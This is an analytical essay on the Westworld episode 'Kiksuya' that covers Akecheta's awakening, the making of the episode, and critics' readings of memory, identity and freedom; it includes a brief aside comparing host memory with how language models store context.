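# Westworld's "Kiksuya" and the awakening of the host Akecheta

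## What is "Kiksuya", and what happens in it?

"Kiksuya" is the eighth episode of the second season of *Westworld*, an American science-fiction series about an amusement park full of androids. HBO broadcast it on 10 June 2018. Carly Wray and Dan Dietz wrote the script, and Uta Briesewitz directed. The title is a Lakota word, which Paste's *Kiksuya Is Westworld's Best Episode Yet* defines as "to remember, recall, recollect, or call to mind". Most of the dialogue is also in Lakota, with English subtitles. For most of its 59 minutes, the episode leaves the season's main characters aside and follows Akecheta, an android whom viewers had previously seen mainly as a menacing figure in war paint. He tells the story of his life, beginning before the park opened, and describes how he worked out that somebody built his world and that he once had a wife in it.

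### The park and its hosts

Lisa Joy and Jonathan Nolan created the series, which ran for four seasons from 2016 to 2022. It is based on a 1973 film by Michael Crichton in which the robots at a park go wrong and kill the customers. The series keeps the park but shifts the sympathy to the robots. Faucheux (2021) points out in *Review of WESTWORLD, Seasons 2-3 (2016, TV)* that the villains are now the humans, who rape, torture and murder androids that can neither defend themselves nor remember it afterwards.

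Delos owns the park, which imitates the Old West of the movies. The androids who play its characters are called hosts, and the human visitors are called guests. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Westworld* entry, guests pay heavily to mix with hosts, usually by having sex with them or killing them. Hosts can kill one another, but their programming stops them from killing a guest. Each host repeats a scripted routine, called a loop, without access to memories of earlier runs. The American Society of Cinematographers' *A Sci-Fi Showdown* describes the same train pulling in every morning and a rancher's daughter named Dolores greeting her father. Then one morning Delos has replaced her father with a host who used to tend bar, as it will later replace members of Akecheta's family.

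When a host dies, staff carry the body to the Mesa, the park's headquarters. Technicians there repair it, update its software, clear its memory and send it back to the park to start again. Hosts the company no longer wants go to cold storage, a level of the Mesa where they stand switched off.

Robert Ford and Arnold Weber invented the hosts. Arnold wanted them to become conscious. He used a maze as the symbol of the inward path he hoped they would take, and Dolores was his test case. He had not succeeded by the time the park was due to open, and he thought guests would be misusing the hosts even if the hosts were not conscious. So he ordered Dolores to kill the other hosts, then him, then herself, hoping the disaster would keep the park shut. It opened anyway, under Ford. Some thirty years later, at the end of the first season, Dolores also shoots Ford, as the last step in his own plan, and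 the hosts revolt.

The second season follows that revolt. Dolores wants revenge. Maeve, a host who used to run the saloon, wants to find the girl who was her daughter in an earlier role. Both have gone through what fans and critics call an awakening, in which a host realises that its life is scripted and acts on that. Whether such a host is also conscious is a separate question. Many of the season's characters are heading for a place called the Valley Beyond. Ghost Nation, the park's invented Native American tribe, is on the margins of the story, and before this episode it had appeared mainly as a source of danger.

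### Akecheta's life, in order

Akecheta is one of the earliest hosts. He had already appeared without his paint in the season's second episode, helping pitch the technology to Logan Delos, the heir to the company. Gizmodo's *Turns Out Westworld Has a Heart After All* says its recapper didn't realize he was the same character.

In his first life in the park, before it opens, Akecheta lives quietly in a village with his partner, Kohana. They have a private exchange in which she says "Take my heart when you go", and he answers "Take mine in its place." Someone at the company presumably wrote these lines for them, but they still matter later.

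One day he hears gunfire and walks into the town of Escalante, where Dolores has just carried out Arnold's order. Among the bodies he finds a toy with the maze on it. He becomes obsessed with the pattern and carves it everywhere, and he begins to hear what he describes as a new voice in his head. The rest of the village grows afraid of him, and technicians take him away before he can make sense of any of it.

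Ford wants something fiercer for the park's opening, so he has the staff turn Akecheta into the leader of Ghost Nation, a painted killer who repeats the same slaughter on every loop. Akecheta says of the change, "This time, I came out breathing fire." Kohana still lives in the old village, but he no longer knows her.

Logan Delos breaks the routine. William, his future brother-in-law, had sent him naked into the desert at the end of the first season, and Akecheta finds him there, sunburnt and raving. Logan wants to know where the door is. "This is the wrong world!" he shouts. Akecheta gives him a blanket and leaves him for other humans to find, but keeps thinking about what he said. According to Refinery29's *Westworld Season 2, Episode 8*, Akecheta's memories then start to return. He recognises Kohana on a trading visit to the village, and one day after that he cannot bring himself to finish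 the killing. Frame Rated has him notice Kohana before he meets Logan. Refinery29's order is probably right, since Gizmodo and Rolling Stone's *‘Westworld’ Recap* also put Logan first. The order matters a little because it makes Logan's rant the trigger for Akecheta's memories of the woman he loved.

He rides out again to question Logan, but Logan is gone. Instead he finds an enormous excavation, the Valley Beyond. Zahn McClarnon, who plays Akecheta, explained in Entertainment Tonight's *'Westworld' Star Zahn McClarnon on His Character's Huge Moment* that his character is looking at the Forge, a Delos installation, while it is still under construction. Akecheta takes it for a door to another world, which the season finale shows is close to the truth. From then on he searches for the Door, but he will not go through it without Kohana.

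So he abducts her. Kohana sees him as a stranger from a tribe of killers and is afraid of him until he washes off the paint and repeats their old words, and she remembers. They set out for the Door together, but they find only ground, because Delos has finished digging and covered the site over. She asks what would have been on the other side, and he tells her, "Somewhere our memories will be safe." One morning, while they are still out in the wild, two technicians take her as he hunts. He returns to the village hoping that they have put her back, but another host is living there as Kohana.

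He then searches the park for most of a decade. He takes care not to die, since dying would cost him his memories, but this is difficult in a park where guests come to shoot people. Once, badly wounded, he reaches the homestead where Maeve lives in her earlier role, and her small daughter gives him water, which he remembers. On a visit to his old village he talks to Wichapi, an older woman who has noticed that her son has been replaced and believes that "the ones below" took the real one. Akecheta realizes that he has searched everywhere except where the dead go.

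Akecheta deliberately lets guests kill him, though published accounts differ on how. In DIRECTV's *Westworld Season 2 Episode 8 Recap* he gets himself shot, while in the fan-written Westworld Wiki a guest stabs him. His plan works, and he ends up at the Mesa, where the technicians are astonished to find a host who has gone about a decade without an update. The new software will take four hours to install, so they leave him alone, and he gets up and walks out.

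In cold storage, Akecheta finds Kohana, as well as Wichapi's son. He cannot wake either, and he realizes that every host there has left someone grieving in the park above. Back in the park, he spreads the maze to as many hosts as he can, hiding it from the staff on the underside of his followers' scalps. Ford eventually comes to question him and tells him to lead his people to a new world once Dolores, whom Akecheta calls the Deathbringer, has returned for Ford.

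### Who is listening

Akecheta tells all of this as a story in the Ghost Nation camp after the revolt has begun. The episode opens with William, now an old man and generally called the Man in Black, crawling towards water after being shot several times in a fight with Maeve. He has spent years hunting for the maze because he believes it leads to some deeper game. Akecheta picks him up and has to speak English to him, because William never bothered to learn Lakota. He does not save William out of mercy. According to Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 2 Episode 8 Review*, he tells William that death is a passage out of a brutal world and that William does not deserve to leave.

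Maeve's daughter is also in the camp, since Ghost Nation carried her off in the previous episode. The sight of William terrifies her because she remembers him murdering her and her mother in an earlier life. Akecheta asks whether she can recall all the lives they have lived, then tells her about his own to reassure her.

His choice of listener also lets him correct the record. In Maeve's memories, Ghost Nation warriors come to the homestead as attackers. By Akecheta's account, he was watching over the child who had once given him water, and the mazes he left there, which Maeve took for threats, were meant to pass on what he knew. /Film's *'Westworld' Review* calls this retconning, or rewriting earlier plot, and the viewer does have to take much of it on Akecheta's word. But the flashbacks also connect to events the series had already shown from other angles, including Arnold's death and Logan's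 exile.

The episode occasionally cuts to the Mesa, where Maeve lies torn open on a table. Lee Sizemore, who writes the hosts' stories for Delos, begs a technician to save her, arguing that she can control other hosts with her mind. She can, but this ability nearly gets her killed, because Charlotte Hale, the Delos executive in charge, would be content to keep the code and let the body die. A technician explains to Hale that Maeve had been reading other hosts' code in the park and seeing through their eyes, using the network that links them. Hale looks at the readings and replies that Maeve is doing it right now.

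The two plots turn out to be one, because Maeve has been listening through her daughter the whole time and Akecheta has known. He now speaks to Maeve directly, promises that his people will guard her daughter as their own, and tells her to find them if she lives. She answers with Kohana's line, "Take my heart when you go." William has already left with his daughter Emily, who persuaded Akecheta to hand him over by promising to punish him worse than Akecheta would.

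Refinery29 and Frame Rated both treat these scenes as communication between two hosts, which fits the dialogue better than Den of Geek's view that Maeve is controlling Akecheta as well as talking to him through the link. Akecheta makes Maeve a promise and gives her instructions, and he would have no reason to do either if she were controlling him. Reading the scenes as communication also leaves the story his own.

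### How it was made

McClarnon is Lakota and grew up about thirty miles from the reservation where his grandparents lived. He won the part with a taped audition of a few lines. He says in Paste's *Zahn McClarnon Breaks Down His Tour-de-Force Performance in Tonight’s Westworld* that he had no idea then that the character would get an episode to himself. In Steinberg's interview, *Zahn McClarnon*, he recalled that the writers were still writing during the shoot and sent him only his own scenes, so he never saw a complete script. On set, Joy or Nolan explained what Akecheta was doing in each scene and why.

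McClarnon recorded the narration later still, in what he calls "a good eight hours". When he filmed his scenes, he did not yet know what he would be saying over them, according to Winter Is Coming's *Westworld star Zahn McClarnon (Akecheta) breaks down Episode 208*. The episode depends heavily on voiceover, and much of his performance was silent reaction to a story whose words he had not read. He gives Briesewitz much of the credit for holding it together. She had been a cinematographer, on *The Wire* among other things, before she directed, and she made much use of the red ground and long horizons of Castle Valley in Utah. In the cold storage scene, Julia Jones, as Kohana, had to appear switched off, but she was holding McClarnon's hand below the edge of the frame.

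He told Entertainment Tonight that the paint was the hardest part of the job. It was cold and glue-like, and Joy and Nolan wanted it to crack like mud. Putting it on took a few hours at first and later about an hour and a half, and taking it off took up to an hour.

McClarnon had grown up around Lakota without becoming fluent, so he worked through the lines with a coach. Daniel TwoFeathers, a fluent speaker who also plays one of the Ghost Nation warriors, translated the dialogue, typed it out phonetically and coached the actors on set. The production also consulted a second fluent speaker, Cordelia White Elk, and an expert on the Lakota people. Ghost Nation itself is fictional. Within the story, Ford invented it from a white man's idea of what a tribe would be. McClarnon told Paste that he found this freeing because he did not have to be actor and cultural adviser at once. Any mistakes in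 the tribe's customs could be attributed to Ford, but mistakes in the Lakota could not, because the language is real.

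## How does Akecheta awaken, and why does he remember?

Akecheta's awakening takes years, and for most of that time nobody is trying to cause it. He awakens by making sense of a toy, a stranger's ravings and the face of a woman Delos has made him forget. The park's staff have several chances to stop him, but they are in a hurry or don't look.

### From the maze to the missed updates

Until he finds the toy maze in Escalante, Akecheta is content with his life and has no reason to doubt it. The episode never explains why the pattern affects him so strongly. Frame Rated assumes that Arnold had already planted the image in his head, which would explain his reaction, though nothing on screen confirms it. *Westworld – This world was not my true home* (2018), on the blog Cathyleaves, compares the maze to a virus or a meme that he carries into his next life and that leaves him open to what Logan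 tells him there. This comparison also fits what happens later, when he passes the maze to other hosts and they begin to wake up too.

A fly settles on his hand in the same scene. Winter Is Coming takes it as a sign that he is becoming sentient, while the Westworld Wiki reads the flies in the series as signs of bugs in a host's programming. In the lab, one of the technicians does notice a fault, an anomaly that has turned up three times, but his colleague from the Behavior department isn't interested. Ford wants a strong, silent type whom guests won't feel bad about attacking, and the opening is close.

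The technicians rush the job and write Akecheta's new role over the old one without clearing it out. According to the Westworld Wiki's timeline, much of his previous build remains in his programming. For some time this makes no visible difference, and he kills as his new role requires. But he senses that there are "newcomers" in the park whom he is forbidden to kill, and he has no explanation for this.

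Logan gives Akecheta the idea that this is the wrong world and that it has a door, which means the newcomers could be coming from somewhere else. Akecheta later sums up his view in a line that Xenogothic's *The New West of Westworld* (2018) quotes: "There isn't one world but many. And this is the wrong one." He is wrong about many of the details, but the idea gives him somewhere to look. He treats it like a hypothesis, and the ride that takes him to the excavation is his first test of it. Cathyleaves points out that the idea later helps him make sense of finding another woman in Kohana's place.

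Seeing Kohana again brings back Akecheta's memories of his own past and gives him a reason to care whether there is a way out, though it teaches him nothing new about the park.

Akecheta can remember because of how Delos maintains its hosts. The A.V. Club's *A symbol tells his story on a heartbreaking Westworld* notes that technicians seem to update hosts only when they die, so a host who stays alive keeps his old software and whatever he has learned since his last update. Akecheta stays alive for nine years, according to Cinema St. Louis.

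The technicians who finally receive his body find that he is running a build called "Alpha 2". In a DVD Talk forum thread, *Westworld (S2E08)* (2018), one viewer noticed that the name suggests software from before the park opened, about thirty years ago, but the technicians say his last update was less than a decade ago. To explain this, the viewer suggests that Akecheta may have died a few times as a raider before he learned to be careful.

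If that is right, his memories of Kohana had already survived several deaths. Maeve's daughter and Akecheta himself provide stronger evidence that death doesn't destroy a host's memories. She remembers William murdering her, and he comes back from the Mesa after his overdue update with his memories intact, though the episode doesn't explain why. His caution may therefore have protected his access to the memories more than the memories themselves. It may even have been unnecessary, but he couldn't have known that.

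### How well the bicameral theory fits

The "new voice" refers to the psychologist Julian Jaynes's theory of the bicameral mind, which the first season uses a great deal. Jaynes proposed in 1976 that until roughly three thousand years ago people were not conscious in the modern sense. When they faced a hard decision, one half of the brain produced an instruction, which the other half heard as the voice of a god and obeyed. Consciousness began, he argued, when this arrangement broke down and people came to recognise the voice as their own thinking. The theory has never had much support as history, but in the series Arnold uses it as a model for designing the hosts. He lets them hear their programming as an inner voice and hopes that their own voices will eventually take over.

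Arnold at first pictured the route to consciousness as a pyramid, with memory at the bottom and improvisation above it. Favard's *The maze wasn't made for you* follows the logic of the series by examining memory first, then improvisation. Arnold later replaced the pyramid with a maze, in which, according to Digital Trends, a host's choices lead it to the centre and so to itself. Dolores reaches the centre at the end of the first season, when she realises that the voice she had taken for Arnold's was her own. According to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, she discovers an inner life at that moment, but not a separate self.

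Akecheta's words are consistent with this model, as Refinery29 notes, but he never says what the voice told him or whose he thought it was, and the staff rewrite him before he can find out. For Jaynes, the step that matters is recognising the voice as one's own, and viewers don't see Akecheta take it. Nearly everything he works out afterwards comes from watching the world and asking questions about it.

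Xenogothic argues that the episode makes the bicameral theory less individual than it had seemed, because hosts become aware of themselves through shared suffering. The evidence is Akecheta's line about finding the other bodies in cold storage: "That was the moment I saw beyond myself." This explains well how his aims change, but it has little to do with hearing voices. The villagers' religion is arguably closer to Jaynes's theory, since they believe, correctly, that beings below the ground control their lives.

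### Kohana and the villagers Delos replaced

Kohana awakens in far fewer steps. By the time Akecheta abducts her, she has a new husband, according to Cinema St. Louis, and seems untroubled. She hasn't met Logan or spent years avoiding death. She once studied one of Akecheta's drawings of the maze, but it only made her worry about him. According to /Film, the old phrase "Take my heart when you go" brings her memory back. Her memories were evidently still there, and she needed a cue to recall them.

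If awakening means recognising that one's life is scripted and acting on it, Kohana has at least begun to awaken. When she responds to the first half of a scripted exchange, she may simply be doing what she was built to do. But in her present role Akecheta is a stranger from a tribe of killers, and her script gives her no reason to trust him. She also leaves her loop and follows him in search of a Door she has never seen.

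Delos treats Kohana as a part that any suitable host can play, but Akecheta doesn't think playing it makes someone the same person. He calls the woman he later finds in Kohana's place a ghost. Jezebel's *Actually, the Hosts in Westworld Have Been Awake for a Long, Long Time* also says that the replacements resemble the people they replace but are not them. Wichapi also won't accept the substitute for her son, and Dolores, as Refinery29 notes, stays attached to the host who played her father when another takes over the role.

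The new Kohana has neither the original's body nor her memories, so it is harder to tell which of the two they go by. Cold storage separates them. Kohana's body is there, switched off, and Akecheta plainly regards it as her, since he says goodbye to it. But he hasn't got her back, because he wanted the woman who could remember him.

His own history is the reverse case, since he keeps one body while his memories come and go. The philosopher John Locke held that someone is the same person only as far back as they are conscious of their past. On that view, the warrior who rides past Kohana without knowing her is not the man who loved her, and becomes that man again only when he remembers. The blog Cathyleaves argues instead that such shallow reprogramming did not change who he was. Akecheta seems to agree with the blog when he says "This time, I came out breathing fire", as if the same "I" had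 been there throughout, but he says it after his memories have returned, when Locke would also expect him to say it. A new body with Kohana's memories would settle the matter, but nobody in the episode makes one.

### Love or suffering

At the end of the first season, Ford said that hosts wake up through suffering. Cinema St. Louis also thinks suffering appears essential, and uses it to explain why the park paired hosts off when so many of them were going to die over and over. William, by then a veteran of the park, claimed not to understand this at the start of the first season. Cinema St. Louis's answer is that a host who can grieve is more satisfying to hurt, as William later demonstrated by shooting Dolores's lover Teddy in front of her. On this reading, the company gave the hosts the attachments that would lead to its downfall.

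Cathyleaves credits love for Akecheta's awakening. Earlier in the season, Dolores called love and family chains that keep hosts from being free, and she had Teddy's personality altered to suit her war. Akecheta remembers his past lives through the kind of bond she rejected. Jezebel also says that love spurred him on, along with the cruelty of the replacements.

Zack Handlen's A.V. Club review combines the two. He says that suffering makes hosts more than machines, but that physical pain isn't enough. For them to suffer, "there needs to be something worth caring about". This also fits Dolores, who in an early episode doesn't want her grief over her murdered family to go away, because it is all she has left of them.

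Handlen's version is the best of the three, but none of them explains how Akecheta's awakening starts. He hears the voice while he is living happily with Kohana. He had loved her all along without waking up, and he hadn't yet lost her. The change came when he found the maze. Love and grief explain why he later turns back at the excavation instead of looking for a way through, and why he spends nine years searching and then lets someone kill him. Kohana's awakening also counts against the view that suffering is necessary, because she is frightened when her memory returns but isn't mourning anyone.

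Tender memories can survive a wipe as well as memories of suffering. Clavin and La Casse, writing about the series' traumatised women, observe that hosts seem to recall especially intense and repeated abuse even after staff have cleared their memories. Akecheta's recovered memories are mostly tender. He remembers a woman and the words they used to say to each other, and this upsets him because he no longer has her.

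### Whether he was the first

Critics disagree about whether Akecheta was the first host to awaken. McKenna, in *Winners And Losers From Westworld's Season 2, Episode 8*, says he appears to be the first conscious host, a decade before Dolores, and Jezebel also says he was first. Xenogothic says he was the first to awaken after Dolores killed Arnold. GameSpot's *23 Things We Learned About The Ghost Nation In Westworld Season 2* says only that he was the first of the Ghost Nation to awaken.

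Akecheta is the first host the series shows completing the process of awakening, though Dolores began it before him. Arnold had been working with her before the massacre, and Akecheta finds the maze in its aftermath. But she goes back to her loop and doesn't finish until some thirty years later. By the time Akecheta abducts Kohana, he has already decided that his world is false and acted on that belief. The abduction happens at least nine years before he dies, and probably a good deal longer before Dolores shoots Ford. Other hosts may also have been awakening without anyone recording it, since Wichapi had noticed on her own that her son was not her son.

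The three main hosts also needed different amounts of help. Dolores had long conversations with Arnold. Maeve woke up inside the Mesa and persuaded two technicians to raise her abilities, then learned that someone had programmed her urge to escape. Tricycle calls her free will an illusion for that reason. Akecheta had no teacher and no escape plot in his code that anyone mentions. Ford's software update in the first season, which gave hosts glimpses of earlier lives, came too late to explain his memories, since he had recognised Kohana years before.

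### Johnson on memory as feeling

Most of the accounts above treat a host's memory as a kind of file, which staff can delete, overwrite or fail to delete properly. Johnson (2020), in *Prosthetic Versus Embodied Memory in Westworld’s “Kiksuya” and Janelle Monáe’s Dirty Computer*, argues that the episode only seems to present memory this way at first. She compares it with Monáe's 2018 film, which is also about erasing memory, and finds a subtler theory in both. She says this theory agrees with recent neurobiology as the media scholar José van Dijck describes it, in which memory consists of sensory feeling and emotion, not data processing alone.

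Johnson supports this by observing that the characters can still access traces of deleted memories and can distinguish memories of their own experiences from implanted "prosthetic" memories.

The reunion with Kohana fits her argument well. Akecheta persuades Kohana by showing her his face and speaking words that once moved her, rather than by telling her facts about the park. His own memory also begins to return when he sees her.

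But leftover data would explain Akecheta's memories just as well, since Delos did a hasty job on him. Deleting a file on an ordinary computer often leaves the data on the disk until something else overwrites it, and this doesn't require the disk to feel anything. The episode's other plot also suggests that hosts' memories are data. Maeve hears his story over a network while her body lies in pieces, and Hale thinks she can keep the useful part of Maeve as code. Later, the hosts who go through the Door leave their bodies behind and keep their memories.

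The distinction between lived and implanted memories is also less clear for Akecheta. Someone scripted his love for Kohana, including the lines that bring it back. But he can fairly call the time they spent together his own, since no writer had to invent a memory of it. Johnson is persuasive about what remembering is like for a host, but the episode leaves open what the memories consist of.

### The decade without a death

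Handlen thought it "strains credulity" that Akecheta could wander for ten years without dying and without anyone noticing, though he liked the idea too much to mind. One viewer on the DVD Talk thread suggested that an awakened host gets the same protection from harm as a guest. Another answered that Akecheta says he had to be careful, and that the episode shows him badly wounded by gunfire.

Akecheta's survival is easier to believe than Delos's failure to notice him. Cinema St. Louis notes that the park had moved Ghost Nation to its outskirts as a challenge for hardcore players, and that even the guests present during one massacre stand around joking with their revolvers. But the hosts share a network, and a company that can find Maeve's signal on it should be able to find a host whose software is nine years out of date. The Westworld Wiki raises the possibility that Ford was shielding him,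 and Cathyleaves finds it mysterious that the senior technician has him updated and quietly sent back.

Reviewers had smaller complaints. Handlen couldn't see how Arnold, who wanted every host dead, overlooked a whole tribe within earshot of the town. He also wondered how anyone could tattoo the inside of a scalp and then reattach it. Winter Is Coming found it odd that Ford would order a more brutal Akecheta, since in the previous episode Ford had blamed Delos for making the hosts more aggressive.

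These are problems with the plot. The idea behind it requires only a mind that learns for long enough without anyone resetting it, so two years of neglect would have worked as well as nine. The update at the Mesa is a more serious problem. If Akecheta can go through it and lose nothing, the missed updates no longer explain well why he remembers, and the years he spent avoiding death look less important than he believes.

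### Memory in language models

None of these critics compares Akecheta with a language model, and the two remember very differently. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. It holds what a user tells it in a temporary context, which is gone in the next session unless the developer saves notes and feeds them back in. Those notes are stored outside the model, where someone can read, edit or delete them. A new model can be given an old model's notes, rather as a new Kohana could be given the first one's diary.

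A model's reports of what it remembers, or of what is going on inside it, are not very reliable either. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted concepts in the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept only about a fifth of the time, even with the best settings.

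## What does freedom mean for Akecheta, and does he get it?

For most of his story, Akecheta wants to escape the park with Kohana. His plans hardly involve other hosts until he reaches cold storage.

### What he sees in cold storage

The retired hosts stand naked in rows, their eyes vacant. Kohana is one of them, and she doesn't respond when Akecheta speaks to her. Then he recognises Etu, Wichapi's son, and begins to notice the other hosts. "My pain was selfish," he says in the narration, "because it was never only mine." Someone in the park is mourning each of these hosts, often without knowing why.

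According to the Westworld Wiki, Akecheta then goes back to the room where the technicians left him and waits for them to return him to the park. He may not know that the Mesa has a way out, but he doesn't look for one, even though he once rode to the edge of his world in search of a door.

At home, Akecheta has to tell Wichapi that her son isn't coming back. Gizmodo describes his plan at this point as closing the door, so that nobody below can take anyone else. By the time he meets Ford, he wants to find the door and take people through it. Both plans need other hosts to understand what the park is, so he starts to recruit them.

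Akecheta marks the maze on the scalp of Wanahton, one of his warriors, who is willing, and the practice spreads. Other hosts have less choice. Akecheta had carried Kohana off by force, and the mazes he leaves outside Maeve's home frighten the people he means to help. It is hard to see how he could have asked first, since a host can't agree to lose her loop until she has begun to doubt it.

### Bryant's revitalization movement

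In *Navigating the Maze*, the museum anthropologist Haley Bryant reads this turn from private grief to a shared cause as a "revitalization movement". The anthropologist Anthony Wallace coined the term in the 1950s for a deliberate, organised effort by members of a society "to construct a more satisfying culture". He had been studying Handsome Lake, a prophet who preached among the Seneca from 1799 until his death in 1815, and came to think that the changes there followed a general pattern.

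Wallace's pattern has five stages. A society gets along reasonably well until its members come under growing stress, and then its culture becomes distorted. A period of revitalization follows, and if it succeeds, people settle into a new way of life that works. Bryant finds the first stage in Akecheta's peaceful village. Delos's rewriting brings the violence and loss of the second and third stages, and Akecheta begins the fourth when he decides to guide his people through the maze. At the end of "Kiksuya", it is still unclear whether they will reach the fifth.

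Wallace also used the word "mazeway" for the mental picture people use to find their way around their world, and he thought a disaster forced them to rebuild it. The overlap with Arnold's maze may be a coincidence. Ghost Nation's name is more suggestive. Bryant connects it with the Ghost Dance, a peaceful resistance movement led by the Northern Paiute spiritual leader Wovoka, and Wallace drew on an early study of that movement. Its followers hoped to be reunited with their dead. Akecheta hopes for much the same when he tells Ford that the new world may contain "everything that we have lost".

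Bryant has reservations about her own comparison. Anthropologists no longer accept Wallace's scheme as a general account of cultural change, partly because it treats cultures as isolated and static between upheavals. She finds the series similarly reductive, since no real people has a single prescribed path to self-determination. She thinks the series improves on Wallace by treating historical trauma as both an obstacle to renewal and a cause of it. But she won't equate fictional gore with what Indigenous people have suffered, and asks what it means to worry about the self-determination of machines while whole groups of people still lack it.

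The first stage also fits poorly. Handsome Lake's followers had their own way of life to renew, whereas Delos wrote the peaceful village just as it later wrote the war party. Akecheta doesn't try to bring the village back. He builds something largely new in its place, using things other people left behind, including Arnold's toy.

### Ford comes to ask

In the year after William murders Maeve and her daughter, Akecheta wakes to a noise at night and follows it. He finds Ford under floodlights among Ghost Nation warriors who are frozen in the middle of fighting a bear. Ford is cutting open their scalps to look at the mazes. He calls the symbol "an idea that was meant to die" and wants to know what Akecheta has been doing with it.

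He puts Akecheta into analysis mode, the state in which staff question hosts. A host in this state usually goes blank and answers evenly, and McClarnon had prepared to play it that way. Instead, he recalled in an interview quoted by Winter Is Coming, "they asked me to freeze, and they asked me to struggle with the dialogue." The site guesses that Akecheta is now awake and resisting the command. That seems right, but his resistance isn't strong enough to keep him from answering.

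His answer is the best evidence that his purpose is his own. He says that his primary drive was to maintain the honour of his tribe, and then, "I gave myself a new drive", to spread the truth. (Refinery29 quotes this as "a new tribe", but he has just been talking about drives.) The staff normally set a host's drives, so Akecheta is claiming to have set one himself. He also says it under compulsion, which makes it harder to dismiss as a boast.

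Ford seems delighted. He calls Akecheta "a flower growing in the darkness" and tells him to leave with his people once the Deathbringer has come for Ford. Soon afterwards Akecheta finds Ford's body among the dead and knows it is time to go.

### His own plan or Ford's

Ford's role complicates the idea that Akecheta is free. On the night of broadcast, one viewer quoted by GamesRadar asked, if Ford knew about the Deathbringer, "isn't that still just programming?" Frame Rated also says that Ford includes Akecheta in his "masterplan". Ford chooses the moment of departure by arranging his own death, and Akecheta does as he was told. Ford had also influenced him earlier. According to Shatpod's *Ford’s Creations*, Ford says that he built Akecheta to be curious but not fearful. Without those traits, Akecheta might have left the toy where it was.

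By contrast, Cinema St. Louis credits Akecheta with a "self-authored purpose" and Ford with only "minimal prodding". The order of events supports this. Akecheta has believed in the Door for years by the time Ford arrives, and Ford comes because Akecheta is already recruiting. Ford also has to ask what the mazes are for, which would be odd if he had planned them.

Akecheta may even have influenced Ford. Delos dug the excavation for the Forge, which holds copies of its guests' minds, and it becomes a way out for hosts only because Ford makes it one. Gizmodo assumes that Ford took the idea of a door from Akecheta. If so, Akecheta was wrong about the excavation until Ford learned of his belief and made it true.

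Ford designed Akecheta's temperament, but that isn't a strong objection to his freedom. Nobody chooses to be born curious, and we don't usually say that a bold child's later decisions belong to her parents. Ford's ability to freeze him is a stronger objection. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Ford approves of Akecheta's project and lets it continue, but he could have ended it that night, and Akecheta could not have stopped him. Akecheta's purpose is his own, but his liberty to pursue it depends on Ford's goodwill.

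### Dolores's war and Maeve's child

/Film argues that Ghost Nation has perhaps the truest freedom of any hosts, since Ford is still manipulating Dolores after his death and Maeve can't leave without her daughter. But if Maeve's attachment makes her less free, Akecheta's must have made him less free too, since he wouldn't leave without Kohana. Yet he was most clearly acting for himself when he turned back for her.

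The three also differ in what they do to other hosts. Dolores wants to defeat the humans and take their world, and she treats her followers as soldiers. She alters Teddy, just as Delos altered Akecheta. In "Vanishing Point", the episode after "Kiksuya", Teddy tells her that she has made him a monster, then shoots himself.

For Faucheux, Dolores and Maeve represent the extremes of vengeance and escapism. Cinema St. Louis sees Akecheta as a "third way", based on enlightenment and empathy, while the two heroines are absorbed in their own troubles. He looks beyond his own family sooner than Maeve does, but his plan is also an escape. It leaves Delos operating and does nothing for the hosts in cold storage, who can't walk to a door. Dolores at least wants to stop the people who put them there.

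### Through the Door

Akecheta wants to go to another world, and he has had to post Ghost Nation warriors to protect the way there. When Dolores reaches the Valley Beyond in "Vanishing Point," she tells the warriors guarding it that the Door is a trap. They won't let her pass, and in the battle that follows she loses most of her own force and kills all but one of the warriors facing her.

Akecheta leads the others to the Door in the season finale, "The Passenger". The hosts see a tear in the landscape with green country behind it, where humans see only a cliff. When a host steps through, its mind uploads to a virtual world, later called the Sublime, and its body falls over the edge. Hale's technicians have given the host Clementine a version of Maeve's power, and Hale has sent her to the Door. As Clementine rides through the crowd, the hosts begin killing each other. Maeve holds them still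 long enough for her daughter and Akecheta to cross, and Hale's men shoot Maeve. It is hard to call Maeve self-absorbed after this, since she came to the Valley for her daughter and lets her go with another mother.

Kohana is waiting for Akecheta on the other side, and she remembers him. One explanation is that Maeve put Kohana's mind into her own daughter's, and the girl carried it across. Kohana's old body isn't part of the reunion, but Akecheta doesn't seem to mind.

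DeLucci (2018), in *Westworld Season 2 Finale, “The Passenger”*, says that Akecheta "made a great Moses", though Moses died before he could enter the promised land. She did not expect to see him again soon, and he is absent from season three. He returns in "Années Folles", the third episode of season four, when Bernard, a host whom Ford modelled on Arnold, visits the Sublime. TV Obsessive says that Akecheta shows Bernard how to use the Sublime to work through all possible futures. Bernard learns that he dies in every one. Akecheta, who once refused to leave without Kohana, then explains to Bernard what leaving would mean. According to the Westworld Wiki, Bernard can go back and sacrifice himself, or stay and let humanity destroy itself. He goes back.

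### Whether a server can be a free country

For Dolores, the Sublime is another false world that humans made to control hosts. Krug (2024), in *Westworld and Humans*, sees irony in it, because the frontier Eden that everyone has been trying to reach turns out to be "a simulacrum on a server". If Akecheta objected to the park because it is artificial, he has moved to another artificial world.

Akecheta had told Kohana he wanted the Door to lead to a place where their memories would be safe. The park was the wrong world because strangers could come into it, take his wife and put someone else in her place. A simulation without those strangers solves that problem, and a host gives up less than a human would by moving into one, because its mind is already software. Lisa Joy described it to The Independent as the beginning of a world for the hosts to inherit, and mentioned manifest destiny, the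 belief that settlers were meant to spread across North America. In this case, the settlers include a Native tribe, and no one already lives in the world they are entering.

The inhabitants also have more control than they had in the park. According to Winter Is Coming, the Sublime is limited only by the hosts' processing capacity, and each host can create a reality to live in. Bernard's fears at first trap him in a loop, but his own mind created it, and Akecheta can talk him out of it.

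Akecheta's new world depends on hardware that others control. Dolores first tries to wipe the Forge, and the hosts survive because she later changes her mind and, as Cinema St. Louis recounts, beams them to a secret location. In the third season, as Faucheux notes, the villain Serac gets Maeve to work for him by promising to reunite her with her daughter in the virtual world. When the fourth season opens, a criminal cartel is running the servers at the Hoover Dam, and a host copy of William takes them over. Akecheta has what he asked for, and it is much better than the park, but he has no body and no guards outside, so he can't defend it. On Pettit's view he is still not free, since whoever holds the machines could switch him off.

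### Does feeling sorry for him prove anything?

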